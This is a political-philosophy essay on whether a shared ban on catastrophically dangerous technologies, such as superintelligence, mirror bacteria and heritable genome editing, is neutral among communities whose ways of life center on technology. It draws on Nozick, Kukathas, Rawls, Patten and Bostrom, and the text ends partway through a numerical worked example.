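# The uneven burden of technology bans on communities whose ways of life center on technology

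## A shared safety rule among communities that want different things

Liberal neutrality is the view that a state should not take sides among its citizens' ideas of a good life. Philosophers have mostly discussed it in connection with religion, culture and private morality, but technology can raise the same issue. A society might consist of many self-governing communities, each with its own laws and customs, under a common authority that keeps the peace among them and otherwise leaves them alone. If the authority finds that a technology could kill great numbers of people outside the community using it, and bans it for everyone, most communities will hardly notice. But the few that exist for the sake of that technology, or for the kind of work it makes possible, will object that the ban is not neutral. They do not claim a right to kill anyone, but they say the authority promised to let every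 community live by its own ideals and has now outlawed theirs.

A conception of the good is a person's or community's view of what makes a life worth living, such as serving God, working the land, or finding out how nature works. The American philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for the things citizens need whatever their conception of the good, such as liberties, opportunities and income. An authority has legitimacy when it has the right to make and enforce rules, even against people who would have preferred different ones. A security floor is a minimum set of prohibitions that binds every community and is meant to prevent catastrophic harm to outsiders.

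### From toleration to neutrality

The demand for neutrality grew out of religious toleration. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) recounts how liberalism emerged in the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries as a response to religious conflict in Europe. Each church had reason to fight for control of the state as long as the state was willing to enforce one faith, and a state that enforced none removed that reason. Later liberals extended the idea from churches to conceptions of the good in general, holding that the state should neither reward nor penalize any of them and should give citizens a setting in which they can pursue their own. Critics reply that no state can do this, because any definite policy rests on some disputed value and promotes it.

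A monastery or a club does not need to be neutral, because people who dislike its ideals can stay out. But monks and engineers alike must obey a framework that covers every community. If its rules rested on the monks' view of life, the engineers would have good reason to regard them as someone else's religion enforced by law. The framework's legitimacy therefore depends, at least in part, on whether its defenders can show each community that the common rules are not biased against it.

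### Two frameworks for many communities

Nozick (1974) gave the best-known account of such a framework in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. The book defends a minimal state, which does little more than protect people against force, theft and fraud, and its last part argues that this state is more inspiring than it looks. Nozick lists some forty very different people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Henry Ford and the Buddha, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for them all. A designer of utopia would have to settle questions for everyone about marriage, religion, the attitude toward death and whether "technology and gadgets" would matter much. Nozick finds it incredible that one set of answers could suit everybody. He concludes that utopia has to be a framework within which people build many utopias and nobody may impose his own on others.

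He reaches the framework through a thought experiment. Each person can imagine a world and its inhabitants, and each inhabitant can do the same and leave for the world he imagines. A world is stable when none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world that they would rather live in. A world ruled by a tyrant is not stable, because his subjects would be better off in the same world without him and would move there. In real life, the worlds become communities that people may join if the members admit them, shape as they wish, and leave. Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that the inhabitants judge worlds by their own standards, so the model presupposes no conception of the good. This makes the framework well suited to neutrality.

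Nozick's second argument is that nobody could work out the best society by reasoning alone, so it is sensible to let groups try different patterns. People abandon the communities they find defective, copy the ones they like, and sometimes return to an old idea when conditions change. A community may be far stricter than the framework around it, for example by limiting which books circulate or refusing to let any member opt out of equal sharing. It may also be technologically bold. In a footnote on genetic engineering, Nozick prefers a "genetic supermarket", where parents choose traits for their children within certain moral limits, to any central decision about what future humans should be like. The framework favors neither boldness nor caution: "people are free to stagnate if they wish as well as to innovate." A central authority oversees the communities. Its main tasks are to stop some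 communities from invading others, to settle disputes that they cannot settle peacefully, and to protect each person's right to leave. Nozick leaves its exact form open.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas disperses authority even further. In *The Liberal Archipelago*, Kukathas (2003) argues that a free society is better pictured as a chain of islands than as a body politic or a ship of state, and he describes it as a set of competing and overlapping jurisdictions rather than a hierarchy. In Norton's summary, the liberal society is the sea and associations are the islands. Each association sets its own rules and enforces them on its members, and those who will not comply leave or face exclusion. Minority groups receive no special rights from the state, but they may govern themselves in illiberal ways. The arrangement serves people with little interest in freedom because it lets them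 live by their consciences, whether or not they chose their beliefs.

Kukathas and Nozick disagree about the state. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, a blog post on a later essay by Kukathas, reports his view that the minimal state would guard the framework poorly and that anarchy would do better. One of his reasons is that a state must tax, and taxes could put an end to communities that produce little surplus. However, he does not rule out every role for the state, according to Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005). The disagreement matters here because somebody must enforce a security floor, and it is less clear who would do so on the islands.

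Both schemes rely mainly on the right to leave. Philosophers treat it as one of several rights of association, alongside a group's rights to exclude people and to run its own affairs (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Freedom of Association*). Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's aim of protecting conscience but argue that his reliance on exit fails to protect it adequately. Kukathas himself, in *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), accepts that the nature and role of such a right depend on the group a person leaves and the society they would enter. These concerns are about members who feel trapped inside a community, whereas a dangerous technology threatens people who never joined it.

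### Why a catastrophic technology breaks the arrangement

Nozick saw part of the difficulty. In his imaginary model, one association affects another only by drawing away its members, whereas real communities "impinge upon one another" and so need diplomacy, self-defense and ways to resolve disputes. Bader also addresses this gap between the model and real communities. He argues that if coercion or the cost of leaving keeps people in a community, their staying does not show that they consider it the best one. An authority that guards borders and exits can do something about invasion and captivity, but much less about a virus that escapes from a well-meaning laboratory.

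A ban on aggression would not clearly cover the laboratory either. Kukathas (2001), in *Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?*, imagines a "Federation of Liberty" whose members consider aggression fundamentally wrong and define it as starting or threatening physical violence against someone's person or property. On a plain reading, researchers who store a lethal virus behind faulty seals have done neither. No one could call their conduct an attack until the virus had killed the outsiders. A security floor therefore has to forbid the activity while it is still only a risk, even for people who have harmed nobody and do not intend to.

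*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes how bad the risk could be. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and balls in various shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade.

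The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- States cannot police reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People act from a wide range of motives, and a few of them would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

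An archipelago of sovereign communities comes uncomfortably close to this description. It exists to protect differences in motive, and its common authority is deliberately weak.

Bostrom also explains why near-universal compliance may not be enough. If five semi-skilled people working for a year could build one bulky bomb with a yield of a few kilotons, he thinks most cities might well escape and civilization might not count as vulnerable. If the same group could instead make a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years, because one success anywhere would be enough. For the same reason, halving the number of people who would use such a weapon might cut the risk of this kind of disaster by only 5 or 10 percent, by Bostrom's rough estimate. He concludes that a state that refuses the necessary safeguards out of respect for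 privacy or personal freedom endangers all the others, however admirable it may be otherwise. The same reasoning applies to a single community under a framework.

A group can cause the disaster without malice. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that only one of two lithium isotopes would contribute to the reaction. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom uses the case to show that the people in charge of a technology can calculate its danger carefully and still get it wrong.

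Research that could kill people in neighboring communities undermines Nozick's argument from experiment, which assumes that a failed community fails alone and that others survive to learn from it. Such research also doesn't fit his categories. Nozick says that almost every utopian can accept the framework, except those who would force everyone into a single pattern. Researchers who want only to be left to their work force no pattern on anyone, so they seem to be exactly the people he designed the framework for, but they may impose a risk of death on their neighbors.

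The security floor does not necessarily have to stop technology in general. Bostrom thinks a general halt is unrealistic and would be so damaging that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He also discusses universal surveillance and strong global governance, but does not judge whether their benefits would outweigh their dangers. A security floor looks more like his narrower proposals, such as having a few closely monitored companies synthesize DNA as a service, so that people could order DNA but not buy their own synthesis machines. Such a rule would never affect most people, but a village of amateur biologists might lose the activity that brought its members together.

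### Five communities and three tests

Five imaginary communities illustrate how a technology ban can burden some ways of life more than others. The ban might cover DNA synthesis machines, certain engineered organisms or some kinds of artificial intelligence, which Bostrom names along with biological weapons and drone swarms as a possible source of a future black ball. A farming community avoids machines on principle and would not use the banned technology even if it were legal. An ordinary city, whose residents hold every kind of outlook, gives up some conveniences and perhaps some cures, but its life goes on much as before. A transhumanist community believes people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits such as aging. A research community organizes its common life around discovery. An accelerationist community regards faster technological progress as a central good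 in itself. The last three are technology-centered communities because their conceptions of the good depend on developing or using advanced technology.

Whether the ban is neutral among these communities depends on what neutrality demands, and philosophers have proposed different tests:

- Neutrality of effect demands that a policy not make some conceptions of the good more or less successful than others, unless something offsets the difference.
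- Neutrality of justification demands that the reason for a policy not rest on a judgment that one conception of the good is better than another.
- Neutrality of treatment, a proposal of the political theorist Alan Patten, demands that policies be equally accommodating of rival conceptions of the good, whatever the results.

A framework that claims the allegiance of all five communities bans a technology that could kill outsiders. The ban applies to every community, but the farmers lose nothing by it, while the technology-centered communities lose much of what they live for. Is the ban neutral among conceptions of the good? If it fails one of the tests, does that failure give the technology-centered communities a fair complaint against it?

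The question assumes that the forbidden technology could in fact cause catastrophic harm outside the community using it. This is a weaker assumption than Bostrom's hypothesis, which he regards as open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. People often dispute the danger of particular technologies, sometimes rightly, but they can simply object that the ban is unnecessary, without appealing to neutrality. The harder case is a community that accepts the evidence, agrees that its neighbors could die, and still believes that the common rules are biased against its way of life.

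## What transhumanist, research-centered and accelerationist communities would lose

How much a technology-centered community loses through a ban depends on what it wants the technology for. A community that uses a technology only as a means to an end can switch to another that serves the same end, but no substitute will do for a community that values the technology itself. Transhumanists, scientists and accelerationists have described wanting quite different things from technology.

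### Becoming more than human

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) says the core value of transhumanism is the opportunity to explore the posthuman realm. He defines posthumans as beings with vastly greater capacities than present humans have. He argues that the thoughts, feelings and activities open to humans are probably a tiny part of what is possible, and that we may be as poorly equipped to imagine the rest as chimpanzees are to imagine human life. He also argues that seventy or eighty years is often too short to finish even one major project, and that nobody knows what Beethoven or Goethe would have become if they were still alive and healthy.

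Bostrom borrows the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you knew it perfectly and were thinking as clearly as possible. On this theory, posthuman goods may already be values for people who cannot yet picture them. This makes the loss from a ban hard to measure, since nobody, including transhumanists, can examine the goods it prevents.

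Bostrom sets three basic conditions for the transhumanist project: global security, technological progress and wide access. Wide access is a reason to hurry, because people die every day without having had the chance to become posthuman. But a catastrophe that ended intelligent life on Earth, or permanently ruined its prospects, would also end the project, so Bostrom calls global security its "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement". He wants people to choose their own enhancements, but accepts that this freedom may need limits when a choice substantially affects others. Other people's disgust at a choice is not enough to justify limiting it. A transhumanist who agrees with him must accept some minimum security restrictions, but can dispute what they should be.

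In *Morphological Freedom*, Sandberg (2013) defends a right to modify one's own body as one wishes, which he derives from the rights to life and to the pursuit of happiness. He reasons that people need freedom to pursue happiness because they disagree about what it is, and that this freedom means little to someone who does not control his own body. The right is negative, meaning that other people must not prevent the change but need not help with it. Sandberg says that no social circumstances justify overruling it. He also objects to global ethical policies, because a central authority's mistake affects the whole society rather than one individual.

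That objection does not apply to a technology that could kill outsiders, because an individual's mistake would also spread to others. Sandberg also says that no other right has any meaning without the right to life, which he defines as a right not to have other people prevent one's survival. People living near a careless laboratory could therefore appeal to his own premises. His argument works best against bans on changes that affect only the person who makes them, such as his example of green skin, and a security floor would not restrict those changes.

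Other transhumanists have focused on how governments decide what to ban. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), a set of rules associated with the philosopher Max More, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. Under these rules, decision makers should weigh lost opportunities against a restriction's benefits, treat natural and technological risks alike, consider restrictions only when the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable, and plan in advance to review their decisions. The rules could allow a ban on a technology likely to kill millions. A ban on a danger that nobody has seen yet would be harder to justify, because the rules also give proven threats precedence over hypothetical ones, and a black ball in Bostrom's urn is hypothetical until somebody draws it. Max More is also wary of global regulation, which he thinks could impose the most restrictive policies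 on everyone, and he lists industry standards, self-regulation and public scorecards as alternatives.

### Research as a calling

The German sociologist Max Weber described science as a way of life in *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave in Munich in 1917. He said that anyone who cannot believe that the fate of his soul depends on getting one conjecture right in one manuscript should stay away from science. Every scientific achievement raises new questions, and the scientist has to want later work to surpass his own. Weber also argued that science cannot prove that its results are worth knowing, so a scientist must already believe that they are. Devotion to research resembles a religious calling in that evidence cannot oblige anyone else to share it.

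In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024), a scientist who worked largely on artificial intelligence from 2011 to 2015, calls his work "a core part of my identity" and connects it with curiosity, imagination and a drive to understand and create. He then began to doubt that he should be doing it, and thought about changing careers, becoming an activist against AI, and taking his book on neural networks offline. He fears "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple instructions with which a small group could do catastrophic damage to humanity. He expects people to discover some eventually if science continues under its present institutions. He thinks the only protection against the ones that no defense could stop may be to suppress the branches of science that lead to them.

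The loss of one branch of science is larger for its researchers than it looks from the outside, where science as a whole goes on. Weber also insisted that serious achievement now requires strict specialization, and a researcher who has spent twenty years on one problem cannot easily move to another. If results matter partly because others will build on them, closing the branch makes even finished work matter less.

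### Acceleration as an ideal

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that societies must grow or die, that growth brings vitality, knowledge and well-being, and that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology created. He lists existential risk and the precautionary principle among his enemy ideas. He believes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and he describes deaths that AI could have prevented as a form of murder. He argues mostly from results, so his own reasons would give him some cause to take a slower path if someone showed him that it led to the same abundance with fewer deaths.

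Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is harder to satisfy. The movement began online in 2022. That July, two of its founders, writing as Beff Jezos and bayeslord, set out its ideas in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They describe life and civilization as a physical process that tends to capture and use more and more energy, and they want to help it toward larger and smarter civilizations. They say they have no particular loyalty to biology as the basis of intelligence. Someone who holds this view wants the process to continue and speed up, whether or not it makes people alive today healthier or richer.

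### Four ways a ban can reach a way of life

These texts describe several different relations between a technology and a way of life, and a ban does something different in each.

| What the technology is to the community | Example | What a ban leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A replaceable means | A club of amateur biologists uses its own DNA synthesis machine but could order DNA from a monitored supplier | The same activity, with more cost and less independence |
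| The only known means | An aging transhumanist hopes that advanced AI will cure aging in time to save her | The aim, without any known way to reach it |
| Part of the aim | A research group exists to build a living cell from scratch out of mirror-image molecules | Related research, but not what the group exists to do |
| Part of an aim that changes the world for people who did not agree | An accelerationist community wants intelligence to move into machines and spread beyond Earth | At most a smaller or slower version of the aim |

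A community can value technology in more than one way. For transhumanists who want a long and healthy life, technology is a means, and whether they could replace a given technology depends partly on their age. An eighty-year-old woman may have only one technology that could help her in time, while a woman of twenty-five can hope that ordinary medicine will advance soon enough. For those who agree with Sandberg that people express themselves by transforming themselves, changing the body is part of the aim. Cloning has a similar place among the Raelians, a religious movement that regards it as a path to eternal life.

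Researchers divide in much the same way. Some want the answer to a question and would accept it from a computer simulation or a harmless organism, while others want to make the thing itself. Andreessen mostly treats technology as a means to abundance, though he plainly also admires progress for its own sake. The e/acc founders belong in the last row because they want the whole world to change.

A research laboratory affects its neighbors only if it has an accident, but if the e/acc founders succeeded, everyone, including the farmers, would live in the world the founders wanted. It is a further question whether neutrality protects such an aim at all.

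### The bans that people have proposed

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories call for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon among them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* adds five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders, and describes the group as the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. More than 50,000 people had signed by then, and a later count was 71,390.

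The institute also published a poll in which 64 percent agreed with the position and 5 percent supported the status quo, according to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. A commenter on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) gives a fuller version that describes the status quo as "fast, unregulated development". If respondents read that phrase, the 5 percent may partly reflect their reaction to it. It is also unclear how many of the 64 percent would support a ban lasting decades.

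For most people, a prohibition on these terms would change little. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the press release for the statement, predicts that other AI tools will help people flourish and solve pressing problems. But the prohibition would block e/acc's central aim, and it would deprive some transhumanists of the only cure they expect to live to see. The second condition, public support, is especially hard on these groups. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, an unpersuaded public could keep the ban in force, and a minority that wanted the technology would have to wait for people who may never want it.

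Legislators had taken up the idea by September 2026. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti reports that the British member of parliament Alex Sobel introduced a bill on September 8 to ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to press for a worldwide ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation. Miotti's organization, ControlAI, campaigns for such laws and has circulated its own draft in Congress, which Miotti says would let other AI development continue. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari was still urging Congress late in the year to ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027.

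CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* describes a joint statement that 22 world leaders had signed by September 22, 2026. They want mandatory testing before companies release advanced systems, independent evaluation, common standards, and perhaps an international institution to verify compliance. CNA does not list a ban among their requests. The rules they request would slow accelerationist communities without outlawing what they do.

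A ban on creating mirror bacteria would affect far fewer people. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and natural predators recognize molecules largely by shape, so they might fail to stop it. In December 2024 the biologist Kate Adamala and 37 coauthors warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, an article in the journal *Science*, that mirror bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create one unless compelling evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to pay for the attempt. They did not ask scientists to stop working on mirror-image molecules, which could be useful as drugs. These terms would leave chemists who want the drugs almost unaffected, but a group that wants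 to build a mirror cell would lose its whole project, and no substitute would be the same achievement.

Proposed moratoria on heritable genome editing would affect would-be parents. Such editing changes embryos, eggs or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. In 2019, after a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited twins, Eric Lander and colleagues called in *Nature* for a fixed period in which no country would allow clinical use. They exempted laboratory research that involves no pregnancy and treatments that edit only a patient's non-reproductive cells. In May 2025, three cell and gene therapy organizations called for a ten-year moratorium. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead. For the few couples whose every embryo would inherit the disease, editing may be the only way to have a healthy child who is genetically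 related to both of them.

Transhumanists also hold that parents should normally have the right to choose enhancements for their children, as *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) explains. A moratorium would deny parents that choice, along with the treatment of disease. The usual reasons for a moratorium are the safety of the edited children and the need for public agreement. Neither involves a risk of mass death among outsiders, so a moratorium would be hard to defend as part of a security floor, even if it is justified on other grounds.

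### What it costs to wait

If superintelligence could cure aging, people who might have benefited would die during each year of delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how much risk would be worth taking to save them, considering only people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, so doing without superintelligence is not safe either. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise kill him, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

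His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Suppose that launching it now carries a probability x of killing everyone at once. The launch raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. The limit depends heavily on the medical assumption. If people could expect 60 years instead of 1,400, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three.

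Bostrom then allows for waiting. People die at a yearly rate m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The initial risk of catastrophe, p₀, falls at a continuous rate r as safety research advances. The best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. In plain words, it pays to wait as long as another year of safety research saves more expected life than another year of ordinary deaths costs. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show what this means in practice. If the initial risk is 50 percent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. At an initial risk of 20 percent it is about eight months, and at 5 percent there should be no delay at all. The 9.4-year wait would still leave a risk of about 19 percent on the day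 of launch, if one puts the numbers back into the formula.

Other assumptions change the delay but usually keep it fairly short. When Bostrom discounts future years by 3 percent a year, the delay rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years, and adding a moderate reluctance to gamble with one's life raises it to 8.4. The exceptions are cases where the risk is high and safety research achieves little. With a 50 percent risk, the same discount rate, no improvement in the quality of life and no progress on safety, the best choice is never to launch.

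Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that researchers should develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely, because they can learn most about safety once they have the actual system to study. A ban on development would stop them before that stage. He also fears that a tightly enforced international ban could become permanent, since the work could not continue anywhere. A framework with many communities normally offers a place for it to continue, but a security floor removes that place. Bostrom adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

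The model has a serious weakness as a guide to rules that everyone must live under. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96 percent of people would pass the first test if each survivor had 1,400 years left to live, because the average remaining lifespan would rise from 40 years to 56. Very few people would accept this as a benefit to the present population. The comparison with surgery has a similar problem, because a heart patient decides about his own body, while whoever launches superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone, including people who would have refused.

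Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less time to wait and less to lose. Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the optimal delay further. He also considers the view that a person who has reached about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years. Anyone who holds this view should want a much later launch, but Bostrom rejects it, citing a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have, but not that everyone should want centuries more.

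A ban that postpones a cure for aging postpones it for the farming community and the transhumanists alike, and members of both die at much the same rate. But the farmers might well believe that a good life has a natural length, so they may not regard the delay as much of a loss, whereas the transhumanists will believe that some of them died because of the ban. The number of deaths is the same on either view, but how bad the delay is depends partly on a conception of the good.

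### Communities that disagree among themselves

Not everyone who admires technology opposes limits on it. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom expresses admiration for Bostrom but criticizes Bostrom's paper for favoring accelerationism, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom was 58 when he wrote this and worried that AI would kill him before he reached 65.

The people who build the technology also disagree. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI firms signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter in favor of pacing AI development. Common Dreams reports that Alexander Wang, the head of AI at Meta, has since urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Neither position amounts to support for a ban. Miotti argues that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction, and many people who want a slower pace would presumably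 oppose the prohibition he wants. An AI company is also not the same as a technology-centered community, since some of its employees work there for the salary.

Still, not every scientist or transhumanist is a victim of the security floor. Adamala worked toward a mirror cell before she decided that nobody should make one. She would now lose little under a rule against mirror bacteria, though the rule would end the work of a former colleague who still wants to build the cell.

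## Neutrality of effect: whether unequal burdens show bias

If neutrality means leaving rival conceptions of the good equally well off, the security floor is biased because some communities lose so much more by it than others, whatever the authority's reasons for adopting it. A burdened community would understandably like this test, since its members know that their laboratory has closed but cannot know what the legislators were thinking.

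Most liberal philosophers still reject the test. Some of their reasons concern what a government can do, and others what people can fairly expect of it. Not all of these reasons apply to a technology ban.

### Rawls's three kinds of neutrality

In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls (1988) wanted to correct the impression that his theory of justice is arbitrarily biased toward individualism. There, and again in *Political Liberalism*, he distinguishes three things people may mean when they ask a state to be neutral. Neutrality of procedure means that one can justify the state's way of making decisions without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to thin ones such as impartiality and consistency. Neutrality of aim means that the state does not set out to favor any particular view of life. Neutrality of effect, or of influence, means that the state does nothing to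 make people more likely to adopt one view of life than another, unless it also cancels or compensates for that effect.

Klosko points out in *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society* that Rawls claims only neutrality of aim for his theory. The theory is not neutral in procedure, because its principles rest on a definite idea of citizens as free and equal, which goes well beyond impartiality. Rawls considers neutrality of effect impracticable. People learn what to admire and expect from the institutions they grow up under, so any lasting constitution will help some views of life to spread and others to die out. He thinks it futile to try to counteract these influences, or even to find out how deep they go.

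Rawls was also uneasy about the word "neutrality" because it suggests equal results. If some religions disappear from a society that keeps its aims neutral, he grants that the society has perhaps failed to be neutral in the usual sense of the word. But he thinks it is more important to ask whether its institutions are unjust to the people who hold the losing views, and he does not think the disappearance of a view settles this.

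Rawls's answer draws on the idea of Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, that there is no social world without loss. As Rawls reads Berlin, values are objective, but there are too many of them, and their demands conflict too much, for any one set of institutions to accommodate them all. Even a just society will therefore exclude some worthwhile ways of life. Rawls says we may regret these exclusions, but he denies that they are in themselves arbitrary bias or injustice. On this view, a transhumanist may be right that a technology ban destroys something valuable and still have no grounds for complaint against the people who imposed it.

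It is less clear that the argument covers a ban. Rawls's example is a religion that can survive only by controlling the state and practicing intolerance. It dies out under free institutions because people who are free to leave it do so. Under a ban, inspectors would stop the accelerationists' project even if its supporters were as keen as ever. Rawls has a separate category for conceptions of the good that conflict directly with justice, such as those that require slavery, and he might put a project that endangers outsiders there. But then the reason for stopping it would be that it wrongs someone, and the justification would no longer depend on the point that every society excludes some ways of life.

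### Two measures of success

Patten's more exact test, in *Liberal Neutrality*, is whether a policy has made a conception of the good more or less successful relative to an appropriate baseline. If it has, the state can offset the difference only with policies that change the success of rival conceptions to the same degree. Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, describes a stricter version, which forbids the state to make any conception more likely to flourish or die out than it would otherwise have been. A safety rule that made every community safer by the same amount without burdening any of them would pass Patten's version, which compares conceptions with one another, but fail Lowry's, because it would help all of them to flourish. Patten's version is more sensible for a security floor, since nobody would object to a rule merely because everyone gained from it equally.

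Patten adapts two measures of a conception of the good's success from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Popularity is how many adherents it has, and realizability is how easily people can pursue it and live by it. The two can move in opposite directions. A ban on engineered organisms might leave the number of transhumanists unchanged, or even win them some sympathizers, while making it much harder for them to live as they wish. The farmers would find it somewhat easier to go on farming for fifty years without being killed in an accident someone else caused, though few people would take up farming as a result.

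Rawls's case against equal effects is mostly about popularity, meaning which views of life endure and gain followers over generations. He is right that no government could trace that, let alone control it. (He also doubts that numbers are the right measure of success.) But a government can often easily trace a ban's effect on realizability. If it forbids making mirror cells, it knows that the people who wanted to make one now cannot. So technology-centered communities can accept everything Rawls says about the hidden influence of institutions and reply that the ban's effect on them is not hidden.

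### Why even basic liberties fail the test

Patten objects to neutrality of effect because almost no policy satisfies it. He credits this argument to Kymlicka and Richard Arneson. Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989) defends liberalism against critics who consider the liberal state biased toward individualistic ways of life. Arneson, however, is one of the leading critics of state neutrality, and his *Liberal neutrality on the good* (2003) is subtitled "An autopsy".

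The argument starts from policies that liberals already regard as just. When the law protects the basic liberties, boring and unpopular ways of life are less likely to survive than they would be if the law locked people into them. A sect whose young people may read what they like and leave when they like will lose some whom it could otherwise have kept. A fair distribution of resources also makes life harder for people whose ideals are expensive. Liberals do not think that they owe compensation to the sect or to people with expensive ideals, so they cannot believe in a general duty to equalize effects.

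The argument also seems to succeed against a weaker version of the duty, one that the basic liberties always outweigh. An outweighed duty usually still prompts some response, such as regret or an attempt to make amends, and liberals offer the sect neither.

These examples show that a just policy can have unequal effects, but not that a technology ban is just. We are confident, even before we look at their effects, that the basic liberties are just, but whether a ban is just still has to be argued. There is also at least one relevant difference between the cases. The sect loses members because the law leaves them free, while the research community loses its work because the law takes a freedom away.

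In *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason*, Freeman (2020) agrees that laws cannot feasibly be made neutral in their effects. He observes that liberal freedoms unsettle both secular and religious conventions, so liberalism at least disrupts tradition even-handedly. A ban on one technology is not even-handed in this sense, because nearly all of the disruption falls on a few communities.

But he also lists scientific and medical research and space exploration among the things that modern liberal governments do for the common good, often against the wishes of traditional religions. For generations, the farmers could have complained of unequal effects that would have favored technology-centered communities. Perhaps those earlier advantages count as the offset that Patten's formula allows. This reply has limited force, because public money for astronomy does not help someone who wanted to build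 a mirror cell, and a minimal authority like Nozick's would not have funded any research.

### The baseline problem

Judging whether a policy makes a community more or less successful requires comparing the community's situation under the policy with some other situation. Patten's formula requires "an appropriate baseline" but doesn't specify what makes a baseline appropriate. Whether a technology ban counts as making a community less successful depends heavily on which baseline is used.

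The technology-centered communities will naturally start from a world in which the technology exists and is legal, so they will see a ban as taking something from them to make other people safer. But the farmers can start from the world before the invention, when they had no use for the technology and faced no risk from it. Compared with that world, permission is the policy with uneven effects, because it gives the technologists new things to do and gives the farmers only a chance of being killed by somebody else's experiment. An authority that declines to ban the technology is therefore not neutral.

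Neither baseline is obviously right. The world without a ban is what would happen if the authority did nothing, but inaction isn't always neutral. If the authority did nothing at all, strong communities could also seize the farmers' land, and no one would treat that as a neutral starting point. If the baseline is instead the world before the invention, then every new technology counts as an injury to people who preferred life without it.

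A compromise would be to treat changes in people's prospects from new technologies as generally part of the baseline, but to count exposure to a lethal risk from one's neighbors as a departure from it. This seems roughly right, but it assumes that people have a claim to be safe from their neighbors' experiments and no claim to be safe from novelty. These are beliefs about justice, and anyone who holds them must defend them as such. Measuring effects cannot establish them, so neutrality must involve more than a test of effects.

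### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how the comparison works. Let the realizability of a community's conception of the good be

(chance of no catastrophe over 50 years) × (share of the community's central projects that the law still allows).

Suppose that without a ban the technology has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe that destroys every community. The chance of surviving 50 years is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. All projects are legal, so every community scores 0.605. If a ban cuts the yearly risk to 0.1 percent, the chance of surviving 50 years rises to 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.951, but each community's score is now this chance multiplied by the share of its projects that remain legal.

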